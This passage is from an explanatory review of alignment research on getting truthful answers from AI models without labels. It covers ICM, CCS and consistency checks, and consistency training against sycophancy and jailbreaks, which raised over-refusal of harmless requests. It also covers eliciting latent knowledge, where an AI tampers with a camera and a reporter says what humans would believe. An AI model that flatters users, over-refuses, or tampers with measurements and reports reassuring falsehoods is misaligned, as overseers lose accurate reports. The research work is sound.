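Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts, so ICM recovered an ability the model would have learned poorly from human labels. Wen and colleagues also used a scaled-up version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model rated this assistant about the same on average as an assistant trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

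Wen and colleagues think ICM succeeds mainly because of mutual predictability. Removing the logical rule hurt results only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label.

ICM was also tested on a task designed to make it fail, and it did no better than guessing. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. Labels based on the word "sun" would have been perfectly consistent, but the model doesn't connect that word with a poem's quality. ICM therefore depends on prominence too, which here means how readily the model associates a concept with the task compared with other concepts.

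*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of this dependence. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as related ways to maximise coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. The pretrained model is the prior, and the most coherent behaviour has the shortest description under it. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice, but the shortest description is not necessarily the true one.

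### Replications and stress tests

Two follow-ups in 2026 suggest that the ICM benchmarks were easier than they looked. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried simpler methods on the same datasets. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones. Another method feeds the model's predictions back as examples and enforces logical consistency between rounds. It closed 83–100% of the gap, without directly optimising mutual predictability.

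They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked label information, because the consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question had to receive the same label. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could label other false answers correctly too. The 90.9% in the table is therefore not fully label-free.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on the two datasets they tried, although they used the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to identify it.

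With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly 10 points. The simple label-free methods improved less, and some collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that a model learns something new from larger training runs, while label-free methods mainly draw out what it has already learned.

Canavan and colleagues then tested label-free methods on data chosen to be difficult. They tested the self-labelling method, as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, along with CCS, principal components and probes trained on easy labelled statements. When the prompt for a maths problem included a professor's answer, chosen at random from the two options, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Altering the punctuation of one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and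 altering its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm because it was more prominent to the model.

They also used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method's predictions matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly every method's did even when the prompt was about accuracy. The exceptions combined many principal components. This result is more worrying than those from the "Banana" and "Shed" experiments because nobody had added the distractor.

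Two further tests examined other assumptions behind the benchmarks:

- **Unbalanced data.** The task was to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which number is larger reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance did not always hurt, since CCS did at least about as well after training only on incorrect maths solutions as after balanced training.
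- **Questions without a correct answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which should get scores near the middle of the scale. Instead, the methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the maths.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding labelled easy examples to CCS. Each sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. In real use, the correct labels would be unavailable, so a probe that had learned political leaning could go unnoticed.

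## Which invariances a supervisor should demand of a model's answers

Truth probes need access to a model's activations, but a supervisor can look for errors without knowing the right answers by comparing the model's answers with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one number is wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which.

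*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general test. The supervisor chooses related inputs, works out how the right answers must be related, and checks whether the model's answers fit. Invariance is the simplest case, but other checks require the answers to differ in a particular way, as the negation rule in CCS does.

### Chess, forecasts and court cases

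Chess programs play far better than people, so no human can reliably judge their evaluation of a position. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its rating should stay the same if Black and White exchange positions. Rotating or reflecting the board should also leave the rating unchanged, but only when there are no pawns and no castling, since pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started. Playing the only legal move, or the program's own recommended move, should hardly change the rating.

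| Change to the position | Positions | Rating differs by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players' positions exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare but serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it uses artificial positions and records the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

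To test forecasting, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events that had not yet happened. They reworded questions, negated them, and asked about quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100-metre record. They also tested Bayes' rule, which requires P(A|B) × P(B) to equal P(B|A) × P(A). The table shows how often the inconsistency exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

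| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent except on Bayes' rule. That check is also stricter, because its score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 is enough for a score of 0.2. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase failures.

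These models are now old, but newer models' answers also depend on wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy only modestly. But models often switched between right and wrong answers on individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

The legal tests show that the results depend on which fact is reworded. One model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When Fluri and colleagues reworded a random fact, the model's decision changed only in cases where its predicted probability had been close to 50%. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most, half of its "no violation" predictions changed, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases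 (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

### Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

These checks use different scales, so their scores are hard to combine. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solved this by treating a model's probabilities as prices and calculating the guaranteed profit a trader could make from their inconsistency.

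Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. In the market they use, a trader can change a probability and earns the natural logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome divided by its old probability. If the trader moves both probabilities to 50% and the event happens, the profit is

log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041

The first term is a loss on the question of whether the event will happen. The second is a gain on the opposite question, to which the model had given only a 40% chance of the answer "no". If the event doesn't happen, the terms swap places and the profit is the same. No other choice of prices guarantees more. In general, if the model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

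−2 log[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

This score is zero when p and q add up to 1, and it gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%. For example, probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and score 0.010, while 89% and 1% add up to 90% and score 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count any score of at least 0.01 as a failure. By this standard, the reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks on questions from prediction markets.

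They then tested whether consistent forecasters were also accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better for both consistency and accuracy, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate.

| Consistency check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
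|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy much better than negation or paraphrase did. The results cover only a limited set of forecasters, and part of the correlation exists because stronger models do better on both measures. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined profit measure is only slightly more informative than a general test of ability. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical testing, did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

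A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always answers 50% would pass both the negation and paraphrase checks. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's corrected prices. This improved performance on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or performance on other checks.

Fluri and colleagues found a similar problem when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both. Large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Consistency may therefore be more useful for finding errors than as a training target.

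### Training models to ignore a user's opinion

Consistency training can still help when the supervisor knows which cue biases a model's answers. One common cue is the user's opinion, since models often agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy). In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) used no correct answers when they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to ignore such opinions.

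1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a sentence in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

The suggested option is sometimes correct, so the model doesn't simply learn to contradict the user. The table shows how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when a cue favoured it. The control model trained on its own responses to unaltered questions. All the test tasks were new, and training used only the first cue.

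| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example has a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes a wrong argument | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The benefit extended to several other cues but not to the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder because it adds no text for the model to ignore. Any version of the question must also list the options in some order. After the training, the model's answers still varied across paraphrases about as much as the control model's.

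The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control model's accuracy fell to 61.1%, so the consistency requirement probably wasn't responsible. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes. A model trained to disregard what users suggest may also disregard the mistakes it needs to repeat.

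*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with one that acts on activations. The activation method minimises the average squared distance between the model's activations on the altered prompt and the original model's activations on the unaltered one, using only the text that both prompts share at the end. This is similar to joint embedding with a fixed target network. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

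| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | Output training | Activation training | MMLU: before | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

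Both methods improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, gained at most 3.2 points and lost some accuracy on MMLU.

The same methods can train a model to refuse harmful requests hidden inside role-play or other misleading text, known as jailbreaks, but the side effects were larger. Output training reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Activation training reduced the jailbreak success rate only to 52.2%, but the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

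Both methods train the model to copy its behaviour on the unaltered prompt, including its mistakes. If the model already gives a wrong answer before the user's opinion is added to the prompt, training encourages it to repeat that answer afterwards. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could become consistently unsafe this way, and they filtered their data to avoid it.

### Models that learn to agree on a wrong answer

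Some training methods reward agreement among a model's own answers, with no trusted response to copy. The model answers the same question many times and receives a reward whenever it gives the most common answer. The question is not transformed between attempts, so comparing the answers will not reveal any error that the model makes reliably. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

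A model rewarded for agreement among its attempts can learn to give the same answer to different questions, much as an image encoder can learn to give every picture the same representation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an example. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered "0" both to a question about the mass of sucrose in a solution and to one about the maximum speed of a wheel. Its reasoning contained the correct results, including 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it received the full reward each time because all its attempts agreed on "0".

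Rewording the sucrose question would not expose the problem, because "0" would still be a consistent answer. Increasing the amount of water would expose it if the supervisor also required the mass of sucrose to increase.

Wrong answers also seem to cause the decline that often follows an initial improvement. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all majority answers with training on only the correct ones. Performance soon deteriorated in the first case but remained stable in the second. Identifying the wrong answers required correct labels, so this test explains the failure but isn't a label-free remedy. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers, but accuracy did not rise with it.

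*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards based only on a model's own outputs eventually led to collapse whatever the training settings, but majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when label-free training works. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a proposed improvement that also rewards agreement across related questions. How much that helps must depend on which errors change from one question to the next.

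### Choosing a transformation

A supervisor first needs to know how the transformation affects the right answer. It follows from the rules of chess that exchanging the players' positions leaves the evaluation unchanged, but there is no such proof that a paraphrase preserves the right answer. If a rewording changes the question, two different answers can both be right, and the check wrongly reports an error. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some may still describe different events.

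Automatic checks make it harder to assess which invariances a supervisor should demand. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to reword benchmark problems and another to discard rewordings that changed the answer. The second model should reject a change from "8 days" to "72 hours", for example, because 8 days is 192 hours. On a set of school maths problems, Phi-4 answered 93.4% correctly in their original wording, but only 38.2% correctly in every accepted wording.

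The second figure is very sensitive to bad rewordings, because one is enough to make a problem count as a failure. The benchmarks averaged about 20 accepted rewordings per problem. If 2% of them changed the answer, independently of one another, about a third of problems with 20 rewordings would include at least one bad rewording (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). Thakur and colleagues did not compare their filter with human judgement.

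The paper's own example may be a faulty rewording. It quotes part of a reworded problem about the thickness of four books, and that part contains several questions but no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which would be correct if the full rewording had lost the numbers. Still, bad rewordings probably don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. The drop remained large when different models generated, filtered and marked the questions, and the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Some of the changes that lowered accuracy most, such as adding a persona, also left the content of the problem alone.

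The transformation must also change the suspected error, as reversing Alice's verdict would in the film-review experiment. Rewording the question but keeping the user's opinion is a poor test for sycophancy, because a model that always agrees with the user would give the same answer every time. In the legal experiment, rewording a random fact revealed much less than rewording the fact the model relied on most.

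| Transformation | Relation between the right answers | Error it can expose | Error that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the players' chess positions | Same evaluation | Treating Black and White differently | Misjudging both versions equally |
| Reword a question | Same, if the meaning survives | Dependence on wording | A mistaken fact |
| Negate a forecasting question | Probabilities add up to 100% | Giving both outcomes a high chance | Always answering 50% |
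| Reverse the user's opinion | Same, if the opinion is not evidence | Sycophancy | A mistake made without the opinion |
| Worsen a criminal record | Bail becomes no more likely | Favouring the worse record | Being too strict with everyone |

Finally, the change should not remove information that the model needs, as changing colour or rotation can do in images. A user's guess about a chemical reaction may be worth ignoring, but a user's report of what happened in the lab is evidence. Training a model to ignore both would make its answers more consistent but less useful.

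### When the answer should depend on the person

Tests for unfair treatment often change a person's age, sex, religion or nationality and require the answer to stay the same. This makes sense when two loan applicants have identical finances, but not when someone asks whether they are old enough to buy alcohol, since the correct answer depends on age and country. The right dose of a medicine can also depend on whether the patient is a child.

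In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups alike. They built eight new benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should not. One question concerns a US clothing shop that bans headwear. The shop can forbid an employee's baseball cap, but it may have to allow a hijab, because the law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice.

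They use two scores. The first is the share of "different" questions on which the model picks the correct group. The second divides the number of those correct picks by that number plus the number of "same" questions on which the model wrongly distinguishes between groups. A model that never distinguishes between groups gets 0 on the first score. A model that always does, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, gets 1 on the first score but 0.5 on the second.

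Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Stronger models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but not at recognising differences that mattered.

Telling models to be unbiased made them worse at recognising relevant differences in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. A supervisor therefore can't solve the problem with one general instruction, and has to decide for each kind of question whether the answer should depend on the group. The benchmarks mostly reflect American or Western norms and don't cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so their scores are weak evidence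 of whether a model adjusts medical advice correctly.

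## Why rewordings cannot separate truth from predicted human belief

A model rewarded for answers that look right may learn either to report what it has worked out or to predict what people will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difference with a story about a guarded diamond.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The diamond is in a building called the SmartVault, which an AI operates because the sensors and machinery are too complicated for people. The AI's main part is a predictor that takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. The diamond may be safe when the video looks good, but it may also have been replaced with a fake, or someone may have tampered with the camera.

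The predictor can forecast the video correctly in those cases only if its internal state contains information about the fake or the tampering. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on scenes that people can judge confidently and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

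Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator looks up what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted video and answers with what a person would conclude from watching it. Their answers are identical on every scene that people judge correctly, but differ when the AI tampers in a way that people can't detect, which is when the owners most need a correct answer. Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and therefore gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

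### Why both reporters pass the same checks

Rewording the questions might seem a good way to expose a human simulator, but it doesn't help. The argument has five steps.

1. Let m(s) be the meaning of a statement s. A faithful rewording r changes the words and keeps the meaning, so m(r(s)) = m(s).
2. Whether s is true depends on m(s) and on the state of the world.
3. What an evaluator believes about s depends on m(s) and on the evidence the evaluator has, as long as the evaluator is coherent. A coherent evaluator gives statements with the same meaning the same probability and obeys the laws of probability.
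4. A rewording changes neither the meaning, the world nor the evidence, so truth and belief both stay the same. A negation turns a truth value t into 1 − t and a coherent evaluator's probability b into 1 − b.
5. Any loss that depends only on whether answers stay the same under rewording and reverse under negation therefore gives truth and coherent belief the same score.

Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a glass copy, and the evaluator sees only the video. The table gives the truth value and the evaluator's belief for each statement, its paraphrase and its negation, in that order.

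| Statement | Paraphrase | Negation | Truth | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is shut | The door is closed | The door is not shut | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| The lights are on | The lamps are lit | The lights are not on | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| The pedestal is empty | There is nothing on the pedestal | The pedestal is not empty | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| The diamond is in the vault | The vault contains the diamond | The diamond is not in the vault | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

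Writing n(s) for the negation, a loss with both checks is

[p(s) − p(r(s))]² + [p(s) + p(n(s)) − 1]² + min(p(s), p(n(s)))²

The last two terms together are the CCS loss of Burns and colleagues. A probe that outputs the truth and a probe that outputs the evaluator's belief both have zero loss in every row. Correct labels for the statements about the door, the lights and the pedestal would not separate the two probes either.

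Adding logical checks, such as conjunctions and entailments, doesn't separate truth from predicted human belief, because a coherent evaluator by definition also answers these consistently. Translation fails for the same reason if the evaluator understands both languages. The confidence term can penalise a probe that follows a hesitant evaluator, but not one that follows an evaluator who is certain and wrong.

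Rewordings share too much information by the standard of the InfoMin proposition, though this is an inference, because Tian and colleagues applied their principle to images. If the four statements are equally likely, two rewordings of one statement share 2 bits, enough to identify the statement. Half the statements are true, so the truth label needs only 1 bit. The surplus includes what people believe about each statement. Stronger augmentation could stop SimCLR from relying on colour histograms, but no paraphrase can remove this surplus, because a paraphrase must keep the meaning. An ideal pair would contain two unrelated statements with the same truth value, but a researcher would need truth labels to build one.

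Like the earlier theorems about image views and CCS, the argument doesn't show which solution training will produce, so truth may still be easier to learn than predicted human belief.

### Consistency across different scenes

Christiano and colleagues considered a broader consistency check than rewording, which was to run the predictor on many inputs and look for suspicious patterns in the reporter's answers. For example, tampering might occur in two scenes with nearly the same actions and video but be obvious to a person in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, it may be a human simulator.

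In their worked example, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping a robber who will otherwise take the diamond. It also has a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. A harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor's model includes this effect, but people don't know about it.

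After the action, the camera shows a diamond about half of the time. A person who sees the diamond considers a successful defence and tampering equally likely, since each seems to have a 1% chance. A human simulator gives the same answers as this person, so its overall figures differ greatly from a direct translator's.

| After the harmless-looking action | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
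| Camera tampered with | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | Under 1% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | About 6% | 0.5% |

Tampering and safety are independent, but the human simulator's answers make them look like alternatives because either one is enough to explain the video. A supervisor could penalise this pattern without knowing what happened in any particular scene, so checks across scenes can provide evidence that rewording can't.

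Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. It could start with the human simulator's answers, find combinations of events that would produce a suspicious pattern, and adjust the answers to remove the pattern. This requires information about the direction in which people's expectations are wrong, which the reporter might get from a model only slightly larger than the human one. Using that model could take much less computation than translating the concepts of an enormous predictor.

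They suspect that some strategy of this kind always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight", and accept that some check might make honest reporting much easier than cheating. Their method is also deliberately pessimistic, in that they reject a training strategy once they can describe a possible case where it fails, even if they don't expect that case to be common.

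Christiano and colleagues were more enthusiastic about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a reporter says that the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes and again after 11. If two connected units in the predictor represent these facts, the connection between them explains the agreement. A human simulator's answers agree instead because it looks for a consistent story that fits the video. They admit that they can't yet define a "reason" precisely enough to turn this into a training method.

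### Evaluators who are swayed by wording

People answer related questions inconsistently. Someone may be certain that the diamond is on the pedestal but hesitate when asked whether a glass copy could be there instead. An accurate simulation of that person would reproduce the hesitation, so a consistency loss across rewordings can penalise a human simulator for copying people's mistakes faithfully.

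However, the inconsistencies are easy to remove without making the answers more truthful. Let b̄(s) be the average probability that a simulated person gives to all the rewordings of s. Define a tidied-up answer by

c(s) = [b̄(s) + 1 − b̄(n(s))] / 2

This answer is the same for every rewording, and c(s) + c(n(s)) always equals 1. Suppose the simulated person gives 90% and 70% to two wordings of "the diamond is in the vault", and 20% and 40% to two wordings of its negation. The averages are 80% and 30%, and adjusting them to sum to 100% gives 75% and 25%. Rounding these to 100% and 0% also satisfies the confidence term. The probe then has zero loss, but it assigns 100% probability to the diamond being in the vault when it is missing.

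### Telling a few candidates apart

Burns suggested listing the few features that pass the consistency test, then picking out the one that represents the model's knowledge. A method like CCS could search for these features one at a time, requiring each to be uncorrelated with those already found. Choosing among eight candidates would take only 3 more bits of information, and choosing among 1,024 would take only 10.

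He suggests getting those bits from questions that no person can answer. On these questions, a feature that represents what a person would say should be near 50%, while one that represents the model's own knowledge should be near 0% or 100%. This test uses confidence rather than consistency, so the invariance argument doesn't rule it out. It works only if people recognise that they don't know the answer. In the example of the glass copy, the evaluator is confident, so the test would not distinguish the evaluator's belief from the model's knowledge.

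Burns also considers a feature that represents what a deceptive AI would say, which would differ from the model's knowledge whenever the imagined AI lied. He speculates that these lies would be easier to predict from the simulated internal states of the deceptive AI than from those of an honest one, and that this would show which feature is which. He presents these proposals as rough sketches, and they depend on there being few candidate features. Farquhar and colleagues, whose probes sometimes followed an implied opinion, doubt that there are so few.

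In 2022, Burns guessed that existing models might represent only something close to what people would call true. If so, a probe could do well on those models without showing that it could separate truth from human belief, because the models would have no separate representation of truth.

Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the two reporters compute their answers. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, so a penalty on complexity should favour a direct translator when the predictor is simple. But as the predictor grows, translating its concepts may become more complicated than simulating a person.

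The order of the predictor's calculations might also help. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a false picture in front of the camera, and the picture later tears. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but a human simulator also needs the later calculation of whether the video will reveal it. A penalty for using later calculations would therefore favour the direct translator. But a careful robber may first make sure that nobody can detect the theft and only then decide whether to go ahead. What people will believe is then settled before the robber decides whether to steal the diamond, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

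Some later proposals, which tested whether a reporter was useful for predicting people, ran into a similar difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the answers a person would give but performs poorly on separate prediction tasks. Unscrambling it can be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so these tests don't distinguish a simulator from a translator.

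For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting an action if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator fails by giving the reassuring answer a person would give, so a lone warning deserves attention. Using many reporters helps only if at least one of them reports the tampering.

### Changing what the evaluator can see

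The invariance argument held the evaluator's evidence fixed, but changing that evidence can change what the evaluator believes without changing the truth. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example also reads a jeweller's report that the object on the pedestal is glass. The next table compares the answers with and without the report and shows the penalty, which is the squared difference between them.

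| Statement | Truth, without and with the report | Belief, without and with the report | Penalty on truth | Penalty on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is shut | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The lights are on | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The pedestal is empty | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The diamond is in the vault | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loss now separates the two probes. Like paraphrasing, this check needs no labels. The researcher doesn't have to know whether the diamond is in the vault, only that showing the evaluator a report can't move the diamond.

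Building such pairs still takes a lot of knowledge. Someone has to suspect that the diamond may be a copy, since a report about the door would not correct the evaluator's mistake. The model must also have information about the copy in both versions. If it learns about the copy only from the jeweller, its own best answer should change too, and the method would penalize an honest probe. The input also has to make clear what the evaluator has seen, or a simulation of the evaluator might not change in response to the report.

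Short stories can meet these conditions. Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves the key to a cupboard. In one version Anna watches through a window, and in the other she doesn't. The key ends up in the cupboard both times, but Anna's belief about where it is differs. A probe that gives the same answer in both versions isn't tracking Anna's belief, but it might still be tracking what a reader would believe, because the reader knows where the key is in both versions.

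Christiano and colleagues encountered a more general form of this problem when they considered asking people to stage deceptions. A human operator would control the vault, try to fool a human observer, and then label the scene with what really happened. The camera might have a hundred software weaknesses that a person could discover, and the observer will miss the tampering if the operator uses one that the observer doesn't check. In that case, a reporter that simulates the observer will get the label wrong, while a direct translator will get it right.

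But a reporter could also get these labels right by simulating a more thorough person who checks all one hundred weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but a reporter could then simulate a person with that extra knowledge. Changing the evidence therefore rules out only simulations of particular, less informed evaluators. To rule out every human simulator this way, people would need to be able to discover everything relevant that the model has learned.

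The problem is easier to study when researchers control both the outcome and the measurements. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* provides datasets for cases where an AI manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. As in the SmartVault, the model has information that its overseer lacks, but the researchers know the real outcome and can check whether a detector identifies it.

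### Models trained to give a character's false answers

The "quirky" language models from the earlier paraphrase experiments, which answer correctly for Alice but wrongly for Bob, provide another test. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

Bob's errors follow plausible rules. In addition problems, he accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he bases his answer on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

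The correct answers remained readable in the models' activations even when the prompt named Bob. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on final-layer activations reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. So training a model to give false answers does not necessarily erase the information about the true ones.

The researchers then trained probes only on prompts with Alice. Her answers are correct and are also what the model outputs, so a probe could have learned either feature. On prompts with Bob, probes on middle-layer activations mostly gave the correct answers. On a scale where 0% matches a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 100% matches one trained to predict Alice's, the best labelled method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, scored 89%. It scored 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

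The results are encouraging for the direct translator because training on cases where two features agree led to the desired feature. But the alternative feature was the model's own output, not a prediction of what an observer would believe.

Label-free methods did worse, especially when their training data also included Bob's prompts. The table shows the share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions, averaged over models and datasets.

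| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | n/a |
| Top principal component | 54% | 36% |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |

The drop for CCS is expected under the invariance argument. When every training prompt names Alice, the truth and the character's answer are the same feature. When Bob's prompts are included, they become two features, and both reverse under negation. The CCS objective doesn't favor the truth, and CCS often learned something less useful. The researchers used Alice's labels to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true", so choosing the wrong end doesn't explain the drop.

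The drop varied a lot between tasks. CCS fell from 93% to 28% on sentiment and from 73% to 38% on addition, but stayed at 68–69% on squaring numbers. The larger training set also added harder questions, so Bob's prompts may not account for the whole change. Training CCS on easy questions from both characters would separate the two effects.

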